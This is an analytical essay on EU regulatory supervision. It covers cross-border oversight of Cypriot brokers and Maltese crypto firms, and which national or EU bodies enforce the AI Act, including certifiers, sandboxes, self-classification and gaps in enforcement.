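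Four years later the reviewers returned to the six authorities. According to CBN's *CySEC welcomes ESMA's follow-up Peer Review Report*, which draws on CySEC's own announcement, they praised CySEC for regularly monitoring cross-border business and called its hiring of 32 more staff "a significant achievement". Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the peer review* (2026) adds that CySEC now tracks its replies to other authorities automatically and answers much faster, with fewer cases taking more than three months.

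The reviewers were less positive about penalties in the follow-up. They recommended that CySEC look harder at firms' records when deciding on sanctions, which means repeat offenders were still a concern. According to PwC's summary, they found that authorities in the largest markets had taken few measures relative to the amount of business and the number of complaints. The improvement is therefore clearest in staffing and response times, where money and better procedures help most.

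The complaints record also seems to have improved. Firms based in Cyprus received 10% of all cross-border complaints in 2024, a smaller share than the year before, although they had 34% of the clients. They received roughly 30 complaints per 100,000 clients, compared with an average of 104 for all countries and about 250 for Germany. We can't tell from these figures how far complaints have fallen since the peer review, because ESMA collected them from firms that differ in what they count as a complaint, whereas the peer review's 4,194 were complaints known to CySEC. Cypriot firms still accounted for 530 of the 769 complaints specifically about CFDs.

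The German figures show that large countries do not always supervise well. Germany had 19% of the clients and 45% of the complaints, though many of these concerned administration and customer service. In 2022, ESMA's reviewers criticised BaFin, the German supervisor, for not regularly collecting data on firms' business abroad. In 2026 they still wanted it to examine more high-risk firms on its own initiative.

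Meanwhile, growth has moved to Lithuania, whose firms went from 500 cross-border clients in 2022 to 2.5 million in 2024, according to Investment International's *Cross-border retail clients soar 39% in Europe as number of firms falls*. A single firm accounts for nearly all of these clients. Complaints about Lithuanian firms more than tripled in a year, to 1,562, although the rate per client remains below average. ESMA (2026) has urged authorities whose firms are expanding quickly abroad to consider the lessons of the review. Another small supervisor is thus responsible for a large share of Europe's investors, and it had little time to prepare.

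### The same problem in crypto

MiCA, the EU's crypto law, has the same kind of passport as MiFID II, and it also gave national authorities a reason to license firms quickly. A company licensed early could sell across the EU while its competitors were still waiting for their licences. Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations* explains that firms already operating under national law could continue until the end of June 2026 at the latest while they applied, and that each member state could shorten that period. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had a head start because Malta had regulated crypto under its own law since 2018.

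ESMA's board, which includes the heads of the national authorities, ordered a review of one of the MFSA's licences in April 2025. The reviewers found that the MFSA had enough staff and expertise. According to BusinessNow.mt, they gave it the top mark for its resources and the second-highest for its supervision, but rated the authorisation only "partially meeting expectations" because several "material issues" were unresolved when it granted the licence. CoinGeek, a trade publication, quotes their conclusion that the process "should have been more thorough" and taken longer.

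MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as confirmation that the regulator was "largely meeting expectations" overall, and as support for Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction for digital assets. Both readings of the grades are accurate. But a passport makes the licensing decision unusually important, and licensing was the part of its job that the MFSA did worst. One case is not enough to judge how carefully it treated its other applicants.

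Recruitment helped CySEC, which had too few people, but more money would not have solved the problem at Malta's MFSA, which had enough people and still decided too quickly. ESMA's reviewers advised all national authorities, not just the MFSA, on what to examine before they license a crypto company, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025).

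ESMA has few other ways to influence a national licensing decision. It discusses individual crypto applications with national authorities and coordinates voluntary groups of supervisors for large cross-border investment firms (ESMA, 2025). In 2025, ESMA and the other EU financial authorities launched a system for national supervisors to share information on whether managers and owners are fit to run a firm. Supervisors had exchanged information through it more than 650 times by July 2026. These measures make it harder for a person rejected in one country to start again in another, but the home authority still makes the licensing decision.

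The French, Italian and Austrian supervisors wanted more than that, and in September 2025 they called for ESMA to take over supervision of the largest crypto companies. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that ESMA directly supervise all crypto service providers, along with the most important trading venues and clearing houses. Luxembourg and Ireland, which have large financial industries, opposed the transfer of powers, and Malta's regulator had already argued that central supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy. PwC still treated the change as a proposal after ESMA's follow-up report of July 2026. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, so a few small countries could not block it alone.

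Even if the proposal passes, the CFD brokers that made Cyprus a test of the passport would stay under CySEC, more than a decade after ESMA first had to convene other supervisors to deal with them. Crypto companies, by contrast, would get a European supervisor soon after the first disputes over their licences.

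## Who supervises an AI company under the AI Act?

An AI company's supervisor depends mainly on what the company sells and where people use it, and much less on where the company is based. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and most of the products their makers build on them. National authorities supervise nearly everything else, and each can act against an AI system on its own market even if the maker is based in another member state. The Act therefore gives no country the role that Ireland has in data protection, and gives AI companies no general licence like the one that lets a Cypriot broker sell across the EU.

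### What the Commission supervises

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the AI systems that run on it, such as a chatbot or a program that summarises medical notes. Companies have separate duties for models and for systems, so a laboratory could document and test its model properly and still break the law by letting its chatbot pass as a human.

Only the Commission enforces the rules on models. A national authority can ask it to use its powers but cannot open a case against a model itself. For systems, the original Act was less clear. It gave the AI Office powers to supervise a system if the same provider had developed the underlying model, but it did not expressly stop national authorities from supervising the system as well. The July 2026 amendments removed the overlap, as a comparison of the old and new wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital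 Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear. The AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for two categories of system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system
- systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or that form part of one (under the EU's Digital Services Act, "very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the Union)

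The mention of corporate groups closes a possible loophole. The Commission's proposal, as Marcelin summarised it in March 2026, covered systems whose model came from the same provider. Under that wording, a laboratory could have put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, then argued that national authorities should supervise the chatbot.

The AI Office supervises platforms' AI systems even if they run on another company's model. It would supervise a very large online marketplace's shopping assistant that runs on a rented model, and it supervises Grok on X. According to the preamble to the amendments, the Commission is expected to start from the risk assessments that platforms already prepare under the Digital Services Act. However, the Commission needs the company's consent to use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other, so it may have to gather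 the same evidence twice.

### What stays with national authorities

Under Article 75(1), as the European Union amended it, national authorities keep four groups of systems even when one company developed both the system and its model:

- systems related to products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts
- safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the electricity supply
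- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, so far as they fall under Article 74(6)
- systems that help courts to research and apply the law

Legislators left these systems to national authorities mainly because some of the sectors already have specialist supervisors. A bank that built and used its own model to assess borrowers, for example, would answer to its usual financial supervisor.

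The exception for police and border authorities is hard to interpret because it cites Article 74(6), which deals only with financial institutions. The rules on who supervises police and border systems are in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception does not cover the police, which the legislators can hardly have intended. The exception for courts mentions only the administration of justice, so the AI Office still supervises systems meant to influence elections, even though the Act's list of high-risk uses puts both in the same entry.

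None of the four exceptions applies to systems on very large platforms, and none covers hiring. The AI Office would supervise a program for ranking job applicants if a laboratory sold it and it ran on the laboratory's own model. If a start-up sold a similar program that ran on the laboratory's model, national authorities would supervise it, although applicants might notice no difference.

National authorities supervise systems that contain no general-purpose model, such as a credit-scoring program that a software firm trained only on old loan records. They also supervise most deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If a hospital in Lyon uses an American chatbot to answer patients, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's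 maker and the French authorities supervise the hospital. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

### Why the Act has no lead authority

The Commission modelled the AI Act on the EU's product safety rules, which have never had a lead authority. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision that is a template for laws on many kinds of product. They noted that the draft's main enforcers, the market surveillance authorities, were also common in product law. These authorities can also order online marketplaces to stop offering a product.

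Product safety authorities have jurisdiction because a product is on their market. The AI Act extends this to AI systems by treating them as products under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 79, any national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules and the company does not correct it, the authority can restrict or ban it on its national market. These powers apply wherever the provider is based, including outside the EU.

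The same approach applies to incident reports. If a high-risk system that a national authority supervises causes a serious incident, the provider must report it in the member state where the incident happened. Under home-state control, the report would go to the authority that licensed the company, and the authority in the victims' country might hear of it late or not at all.

This is inconvenient for a company with customers in many countries. Several authorities can investigate it at once and reach different conclusions about the same program, which the GDPR's one-stop shop was supposed to prevent. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that the Act's reliance on national authorities could make enforcement uneven. The comment predates the amendments, which reduced the risk for the largest laboratories but not for most other companies.

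Product safety law also suits some AI systems better than others. An inspector can buy a phone charger, test it and show that it overheats. A hiring program that discriminates may look harmless in any single case, and the discrimination may become evident only across thousands of applications. The provider can also change the program overnight. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that earlier laws of this type had never imposed duties on users once they had installed a product. The AI Act imposes such duties on deployers, and product inspectors have little experience of supervising them.

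### A chatbot sold from Dublin

If a laboratory in California develops a model and a chatbot that runs on it, and its Irish subsidiary sells the chatbot throughout the EU, the Commission alone supervises the model. The AI Office alone supervises the chatbot, whichever company counts as its provider, because both belong to the same group.

Only the AI Office can open an investigation into the company under the Act, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can demand documents, order the company to give it access to the chatbot, prohibit the destruction of data and inspect the Dublin office. Ireland assists, and the AI Office must notify the Irish authority before an inspection and send it copies of requests for information. If Irish law requires a warrant, an Irish judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary.

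If the AI Act had copied the GDPR, an Irish body would have led the case. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed the enterprise minister as Ireland's contact point. The minister's department also oversees the agency that attracts foreign companies to the country. The Act requires national authorities to be independent, but a minister with both tasks would have found it hard to persuade other countries that the supervision was independent.

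The AI Office can order the company to correct the chatbot and can restrict or withdraw it if necessary. It must first notify the authority in each market where the decision would apply. It can also accept commitments from the company, make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them. A French authority that suspects a breach cannot itself ban the chatbot under the AI Act, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

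Only the AI Office may fine an AI company, and it may do so for a breach of any provision that applies to the company. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until the company complies with an order. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine, and it may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Irish courts, where technology companies have delayed billions of euros in data protection fines, would have no role.

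An AI company could still benefit from a long case, because the AI Office can impose a fine only within five years of a breach, or of the day the breach ends if it is continuing. The Irish data protection inquiry into LinkedIn lasted six years. The Commission has yet to specify what interrupts the five-year period, and a company could escape a fine if the interruptions are defined too narrowly.

The Irish seat still matters for data protection, because the AI Act does not change the GDPR. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) would still be the lead authority for the company's use of Europeans' personal data, provided that the company makes its decisions about that data in Ireland. A chatbot that invents false claims about a living person could therefore involve both the DPC, over the person's data, and the AI Office, over the company's duties as an AI provider.

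### A hiring tool sold from Malta

Suppose a company in Malta sells German employers a program that ranks job applicants. The program runs on a general-purpose model that the company rents from an unrelated laboratory. The Commission supervises the model, and national authorities supervise the program. The AI Office has no exclusive power over the program because different companies developed the program and the model.

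Until December 2027, when the strictest duties for hiring software start to apply, the authorities can enforce the bans and the transparency rules. They could act if the program judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, which would probably breach the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

**Who may investigate?** The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, is Germany's authority for most AI systems, including this one. Its powers come from the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which took effect on 29 July 2026, the day after its publication, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). A rejected applicant in Leipzig can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur in her own language. The agency must take her complaint into account, but the AI Act does not guarantee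 her a decision.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the Bundesnetzagentur can require the Maltese company to hand over its documentation and the data it used to develop and test the program, and can examine both remotely. If this evidence is not enough, it can demand the source code. Supervisors in the countries where Cypriot brokers found clients had no such direct power. The Bundesnetzagentur would still need Malta's help to search the company's office.

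The Act lets providers classify some systems as harmless, so the company might claim that its program is not high-risk. The Bundesnetzagentur can review that claim and impose a fine if the company made it to avoid the rules. If the rented model causes a problem and the laboratory will not share the relevant information, the Bundesnetzagentur can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

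Malta's authority can investigate as well, and so can Austria's if employers there use the program. None of them has to wait for the others. The Commission's list of national contact points had no entry for Malta in April 2026, so under a system with a lead authority, the applicant would have had no authority to complain to. The list had no entry for Germany either, but Germany could fix that by passing its own law.

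The Bundesnetzagentur can order the company to correct or withdraw the program within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the Bundesnetzagentur can ban the program, but only in Germany. A procedure between the member states can extend a national ban to the rest of the EU. Malta has the same powers on its own market. If either country orders a correction, the company must correct the program everywhere in the EU where it has sold it.

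The Bundesnetzagentur can fine the Maltese company for breaking the rules on high-risk systems and the German employers for breaching their own duties. Collecting a fine may be harder than banning the program if all the company's money is in Malta.

National law still affects some penalties. In Germany, an employer that refuses to explain to a rejected applicant how an AI hiring program influenced the decision faces a fine of up to €50,000. The same limit applies to a company that fails to hand over certain documents. The AI Office can fine a breach of any provision under the Act's general scale, which is much higher. A laboratory that used its own hiring program on its own applicants and refused to explain the result could therefore pay far more than a German employer.

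Moving from Malta to Cyprus would change none of this, since the company's customers would still be in Germany. Its seat matters more for data protection. If it uses applicants' data for its own purposes, such as improving the program, the Maltese data protection authority would normally lead its supervision. The German data protection authorities would still supervise how a German employer with no offices abroad uses the data.

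### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who acts first | Can other states act? | Can an EU body overrule? | What a change of seat achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The lead authority, where the firm has its main establishment | They can object to its draft decision, or take emergency measures at home | Yes, the EDPB can settle disputes by binding decision | A new lead authority, if decisions about data move too |
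| Online gambling | The state that licensed the operator, and each state where it has players | Yes, under their own gambling laws | No EU regulator exists, but the Court of Justice can rule on EU law | A new licence, but no right to sell in other states |
| Investment services | The authority that licensed the firm | Only in narrow circumstances, after going to the home authority | Rarely: ESMA mostly issues recommendations, but can restrict a product across the EU | A new supervisor for sales in the whole EU |
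| AI Act: systems under national authorities | Any state where people buy or use the system | Yes, each on its own market | Yes, the Commission can decide whether a disputed ban is justified | Very little |
| AI Act: systems under the AI Office | The AI Office | They can only ask it to act | The AI Office is part of an EU body, and the Court of Justice reviews its decisions | Nothing |

Under the AI Act, no national authority can lead on most of the largest companies the way Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does under the GDPR. The companies most likely to settle in Dublin tend to build products on their own models, so the AI Office supervises them. But a single authority still decides, and other countries have less influence over it than over the DPC, because the Act gives them no procedure for objecting if the AI Office declines to act against a chatbot. A company cannot get a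 more lenient supervisor by moving, but it would benefit from a slow AI Office wherever it settled.

A Maltese AI company cannot argue, as the casinos did, that its home state's approval should be enough in other countries, because the Act expressly lets each country enforce the common rules in its own market. Malta could still try to protect a local company's assets, as it did when it told its courts to refuse foreign gambling judgments. It would find this harder to justify, because it could not call another country's rules unreasonable when the same rules apply in Malta.

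The rules themselves can reproduce the Cypriot pattern only where one state's decision has effect in the others, as it can for financial firms, certifiers and sandboxes. For ordinary AI systems, the nearest equivalent would be a company with a lenient home authority and customers so scattered that no other authority thinks it worth acting.

In an invented example, an investigation costs €1 million and a hiring program causes €5 million of harm a year. If the harm is spread evenly over the EU's population, even Germany bears only about €0.93 million of it and might leave the case to the company's home state. If all the program's customers are in Germany, the whole €5 million falls there, and the Bundesnetzagentur has good reason to act whatever Malta does.

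## Where can an AI company still choose its authority?

Any member state can act against most AI systems on its own market, so an AI company usually gains little by moving to a country with a lenient authority. It can still choose who certifies some of its systems, which country licenses it as a bank or insurer, and where it tests new products. A company gains more from a choice if other countries have to accept the result, but it can also benefit when an authority does not check. The table ranks the choices by how much a company could gain from a lenient or inattentive authority.

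| What the company chooses | Effect in other member states | Evidence that companies use it to find leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A certifier | Its certificate counts everywhere | An undercover test of medical device certifiers; conjecture for AI |
| 2. A country that licenses it as a financial firm | Unsettled | Circumstantial for brokers; conjecture for AI |
| 3. Its own finding that a system is not high-risk | None, though its home authority is the likeliest to check | Similar conduct under other laws; conjecture for AI |
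| 4. A sandbox | Protection from fines, and a report that others must consider | Conjecture |
| 5. A country for real-world tests | None | Conjecture |
| 6. A representative's address, or a corporate structure | Almost none | Conjecture |

In 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy* catalogued ways to obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. It reported little documentation of companies doing so and relied mostly on precedents from other fields. The strictest duties still do not apply, so companies have had little reason to try.

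### Certifiers

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, assess their own compliance and need no outside certificate. According to the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, a provider needs a notified body in two situations:

- The system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, sorts them into categories by such data, or recognises their emotions, and the provider has not fully applied official European standards.
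- The system belongs to a product, such as a lift or one of many medical devices, for which EU safety law already requires outside certification.

The European standards are late. If they are still missing when the rules take effect in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every provider of a biometric system on the Act's high-risk list will need a certifier.

A provider may pick any notified body, in any member state, that is competent for its type of system. A Portuguese company can use a Slovak notified body for a product it sells in Sweden. The main exception is biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, where the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

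Certifiers compete for fees from the providers whose systems they assess. If 20 certifiers each had an independent 10% chance of approving an unsafe system, a provider that could try them one after another would have an 88% chance of getting a certificate. Adding certifiers therefore makes it easier to find a lax one, whereas adding authorities that can punish a breach makes punishment more likely. The Act partly guards against this by requiring providers to declare that they have not filed the same application elsewhere, and certifiers to tell one another about certificates they refuse. A company can still start with the certifier it expects to be the most lenient.

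EU medical device law has relied on notified bodies to certify products since the 1990s. In 2010 the French authorities withdrew breast implants that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries had received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system, but it announced its inspections in advance, so PIP had time to hide the silicone. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Because PIP deceived its notified body, the scandal is better evidence of weak checks than of jurisdiction shopping.

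An undercover test in 2012 came closer to showing that shopping could work. Reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and a hip implant that resembled a type known to harm patients. They approached certifiers in several countries and found at least one willing to approve the design. The test could not show how many real manufacturers had shopped for a certifier in this way.

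In 2013 the EU responded with joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a certifier alongside its national authority. It made them part of its main medical device law in 2017. The number of certifiers fell from about 80 before the reform to fewer than 60 by 2018. The remaining certifiers struggled to meet demand, and in 2023 legislators gave manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

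The AI Act has no joint assessment of its own. A would-be certifier applies to the authority responsible for certifiers in its own country, which examines it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is already accredited, and two months if it is not. If anyone objects, the Commission decides. It can also investigate a certifier later and, if the home state does nothing, suspend or withdraw its designation. These are strong powers, but other countries have to judge a new certifier from documents alone.

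The July 2026 amendments let a certifier apply once and be assessed once under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. The European Union gives its two medical device regulations as examples, so certifiers of medical AI should still face a joint assessment, but a body that certifies only biometric systems would not. A weak national authority could therefore do the most damage in facial and emotion recognition.

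The amendments also let a body that already certifies products under EU safety law assess the AI in them before it is designated under the AI Act, provided that its national authority has checked its independence and competence. According to the preamble, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. But Article 43 only requires the body to apply for designation by 28 January 2028, so a body still waiting for a decision in February 2028 could argue that it may continue.

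The high-risk rules for these products do not apply until August 2028, so few manufacturers will need a certificate during the 18 months. But a certificate for AI in a product can last up to five years, and a manufacturer that expects a stricter examination later has a reason to apply early.

The largest AI developers can no longer choose their authority for some systems. If a laboratory builds an emotion recognition system on its own general-purpose model, and the system needs a certificate, the laboratory has to apply to the Commission. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body does it badly.

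One decision about certificates still depends on where the provider is based. When a certifier loses its designation, the certificates it issued properly can stay valid across the EU for nine months if another certifier takes over and the authority in the provider's home state confirms that the systems pose no risk. The home authority can then extend the certificates by three months at a time, for up to another year. A lenient home authority could therefore help keep a doubtful system on sale in 27 countries, but only if a second certifier is willing to take responsibility for it.

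### Financial licences

Article 74(6) of the AI Act makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk systems that banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms sell or use as a direct part of their financial services. A member state may name a different authority. The Act's high-risk list contains only two specifically financial uses: judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risks or setting prices for their life and health insurance. It does not include the algorithms a Cypriot broker might use to find customers for contracts for difference (CFDs).

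Suppose a bank licensed in Cyprus uses its passport to lend online, and its program scores 100,000 applicants a year, 95,000 of them in Germany. If the program wrongly rejects older applicants, nearly all the victims are in Germany, but it is less clear whether the Cypriot or the German authority should act.

The case for Cyprus rests on the wording of Article 74(6), which refers to the authority responsible for the firm's financial supervision. For a bank that lends abroad under a passport, that is mainly the home supervisor. The bank must also assess the program's effect on fundamental rights and send the results to "the market surveillance authority", and the singular suggests that there is only one.

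The arguments for Germany are better. Article 74 assigns products, police systems and financial systems to different kinds of authority within each country, but does not determine which country's authority is responsible. EU law on market surveillance also defines these authorities by the territory in which they work. Legislators called the AI Office "exclusively competent" where they wanted it alone to supervise certain systems, but wrote nothing similar about a bank's home supervisor. A court would therefore probably let Germany act, but until one rules, the bank can argue that only Cyprus may.

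Even if Germany can act, the Cypriot supervisor would keep some influence. Under the Act, a bank that uses a high-risk system fulfils its duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules in financial law. The home supervisor normally checks whether the bank follows those rules. A German authority might struggle to prove that the bank monitored its system badly after the Cypriot supervisor had approved its governance.

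A bank is also harder to set up under a lenient supervisor than a brokerage. In the euro area, which includes Cyprus, the European Central Bank grants banking licences, while CySEC licenses brokers on its own. Insurers are more like brokers, because national supervisors license them and they have a passport too. A health insurer could settle in a small state and use a program that its home supervisor never examines to price policies for customers across the EU.

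A technology group could use a financial licence to change its AI supervisor. If it sold a credit-scoring system built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the system. If the group's licensed bank provided the system as part of its lending, a national financial supervisor would take over under Article 74(6). The text leaves this possible, but no group is known to have tried it.

### Declaring a system harmless

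A provider can avoid most of the high-risk duties by concluding that its system does not belong in that category, even if the Act lists its field of use. The system must not pose a significant risk, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report.
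- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace a person's judgement without proper review.
- It only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. The Maltese program that ranks job applicants therefore probably could not qualify for the exemption, since it judges them from their personal data. A program that only converts CVs into a standard layout probably could. Many products will fall between these two, and their makers are the first to decide whether they are high-risk.

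*Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that making a system comply with the Act can cost as much as €400,000. If a provider faces that cost, expects a fine of €2 million (an invented figure) for a false classification, and cares only about money, it will comply only if the chance of being caught and fined, which depends on who checks the classification, is above 20%.

Any country where the system is on sale can ask for the provider's written assessment and overrule it. Its authority must first know that the system exists, though, and the amendments have made this harder. Providers must still enter these systems in an EU database, but they no longer have to summarise why a system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is on sale. A French inspector can therefore no longer use the entries to find which of these systems are on sale in France. The EU justified the shorter entry as a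 way to cut costs, while describing registration as crucial for market surveillance.

The database still lists each provider's name and address, so authorities can identify companies in their own country, and they probably share a language with them. Authorities elsewhere are more likely to depend on complaints, and people the software has treated unfairly may not know that it was involved. A company's address therefore affects which authority is likely to act first, though it does not limit any other country's powers. A company with a passive home authority and customers in many countries may never have to defend its classification.

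Companies have exploited categories in this way under other laws. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of Chrysler, which designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. The company imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, then removed the rear seats. The paper suggests that independent assessors should judge an AI system's risk. That would address self-serving classifications, but letting providers choose their assessors would bring back the problem of lenient certifiers.

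### Sandboxes

A company can join another country's sandbox without moving there. Sandboxes must be open to any provider that meets the selection criteria, and small firms can take part for free. Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, but several states can share one. The AI Office may open its own for the systems it supervises.

If a company in a sandbox keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, "the authorities" may not fine it for breaking the AI Act. That phrase is not limited to the authority that runs the sandbox, and the Commission must adopt rules to ensure that participation "carries the same legal effects across the Union". If a Maltese sandbox gave a company bad advice and the company followed it, France could apparently still make the company correct the system but not fine it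 for what it did in the sandbox. It is less clear whether the protection continues once the system is on sale.

The protection can extend to other laws. If a data protection authority helps supervise the project and gives guidance, the company is also safe from fines under data protection law. If the company's lead authority under the GDPR is in another country, the Act leaves open whether that authority is bound by guidance it did not give.

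At the end of its time in a regulatory sandbox, the company receives an exit report on what it did and learned. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies in all member states must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. A generous report from one country could therefore help a company throughout the EU, but no authority has to accept its conclusions.

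Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, examines the risk of "sandbox arbitrage" in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. She expects countries to differ in their expertise, admission criteria and reading of the Act, partly because they had to start designing sandboxes before the Commission had issued detailed rules. They also want to attract AI businesses. Companies would then prefer authorities with a reputation for being friendly or offering an easier path. She calls for firm common rules from the Commission and coordination through the AI Board, where the member states meet, rather than a single central sandbox.

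Her article also gives reasons to doubt that many companies would bother. A sandbox authority cannot suspend the Act's requirements, and an exit report does not create a legal presumption that the system complies. Participants remain liable for harm to third parties and must show regulators how their product works internally. Large companies may prefer to apply European standards with their own lawyers.

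Ahern bases the prediction partly on sandboxes for financial technology, which about 70% of member states had in 2024. The EU never harmonised those, and only some regulators were willing to relax rules for participants. AI companies will have less to choose between. Spain's AI sandbox received 44 applications in its first round and accepted 12, so there is some demand, but it is unclear whether any applicant had compared it with another country's. The value of exit reports could differ between countries. According to a source that Ahern cites, Luxembourg's sandbox will not certify systems but will offer "an assurance of compliance".

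### Tests in the real world

Outside a sandbox, a provider can test a high-risk system on real people before selling it. The provider must send a plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more.

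If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A company therefore benefits from choosing a country whose authority is too busy to read the plan, even if that authority is not lenient. Approval by silence also leaves no decision for anyone to criticise.

But a small state lacks the incentive that makes it lenient towards exporters, because the test subjects live in the country that approves the test and its own voters bear most of the risk. The approval has no effect elsewhere, so a company that wants to run the same test in Austria must ask the Austrian authority. The company mainly saves time, since it can use the results to prepare a product for the whole EU.

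New Article 60a extends testing to AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as cars, aircraft, trains and, since the amendments, machinery. Each member state decides whether to allow it. A state that allows it must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using the framework, but it does not need the Commission's approval. Countries could therefore compete to host trials of, say, driverless vehicles.

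National frameworks under Article 60a must include many of the ordinary safeguards, such as consent and the power to make unannounced inspections. They do not have to copy the rule that treats an authority's silence as approval, and the company and the authority must agree on a testing plan. They also do not have to require that decisions can be reversed, presumably because a vehicle's braking cannot be undone. Article 60a has been in force only since July 2026, so it is too early to know which countries will use it or how much their frameworks will differ.

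### Representatives and subsidiaries

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a company based outside it must appoint an authorised representative in a member state of its choice. The representative keeps documents, answers the authorities' questions, and must end the arrangement if it believes the company is breaking the Act. A German authority can still act against the system if people use it in Germany, so appointing a representative in Malta gives the company little more than a convenient address.

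A provider's address determines who receives some information. If a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office causes a serious incident, the provider reports it to the Office, which must then inform the country where the provider or its representative is based. The amendments do not mention the country where the incident happened. If a provider based in Ireland reported an incident in a Spanish school, the Office could therefore notify Ireland but not Spain, although nothing prevents it from telling Spain as well.

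Corporate structure matters more, because it can decide whether the AI Office or a national authority is in charge. Splitting a model and a chatbot between two subsidiaries no longer keeps the chatbot outside the Office's remit, because the European Union extended that remit to providers that belong to the "same undertaking".

In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can consist of several companies if one of them controls the others. If the courts apply that meaning here, moving a chatbot to a wholly owned subsidiary in Malta would not change which authority supervises it. The outcome is less clear for a joint venture, such as a company that is half owned by a laboratory and sells a chatbot based on the laboratory's model. It could depend on who controls the company in practice, which could be disputed for a long time.

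When a laboratory licenses its model to an independent company, the supervisor changes, as the legislators intended. The same can happen when a customer gives an existing system a new purpose. If an employer's software supplier turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the supplier becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and national authorities supervise the tool. The laboratory does not have to help the supplier comply if the laboratory has clearly specified that its chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

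*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how providers could define their products' purposes narrowly to pass duties on to customers. For a laboratory, the change of supervisor would be a side effect, since the laboratory would gain far more from having no duties for the hiring tool. Every country where employers used the tool could still act against the supplier.

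## Do national authorities have the staff and legal powers to enforce the AI Act?

A member state's right to act against AI systems on its own market is of little use unless its authority has inspectors and the legal power to send them in. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. Ireland, Malta and Cyprus named theirs before Germany and Austria. These dates are a poor guide to how well each country will enforce the Act, because a government can name an authority quickly but usually has to pass a law to give it powers and find money to staff it.

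### Which countries have named an authority

Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors certifiers. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, nine states had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026. Twelve had named only one, or had announced or proposed their choices, and six had named neither. Germany has since passed its law, so the number of states with both is probably now ten.

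In spring 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight states, and three of those (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still had to confirm their choice. The list had no entries for Denmark or Finland, although both already had national AI laws, so a missing entry may mean only that a state's notification has not reached the list.

The tracker's top category can be too broad. It included Denmark, although B.T. reported in August that the country had no supervisor for chatbots. Spain created a specialised AI agency in 2023, before any other member state, but was in the middle category because part of its law was still a draft.

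### What an authority cannot do without a national law

The AI Act binds companies directly, so a firm in Vienna that builds a facial recognition database from scraped images breaks the law even if Austria has not appointed an authority to enforce it. The Act also gives authorities powers to investigate, but national law must specify which body holds them, when its inspectors may enter a building, who decides on a fine and where the company can appeal. Without such a law, an authority may be able to do little more than answer questions and write to companies.

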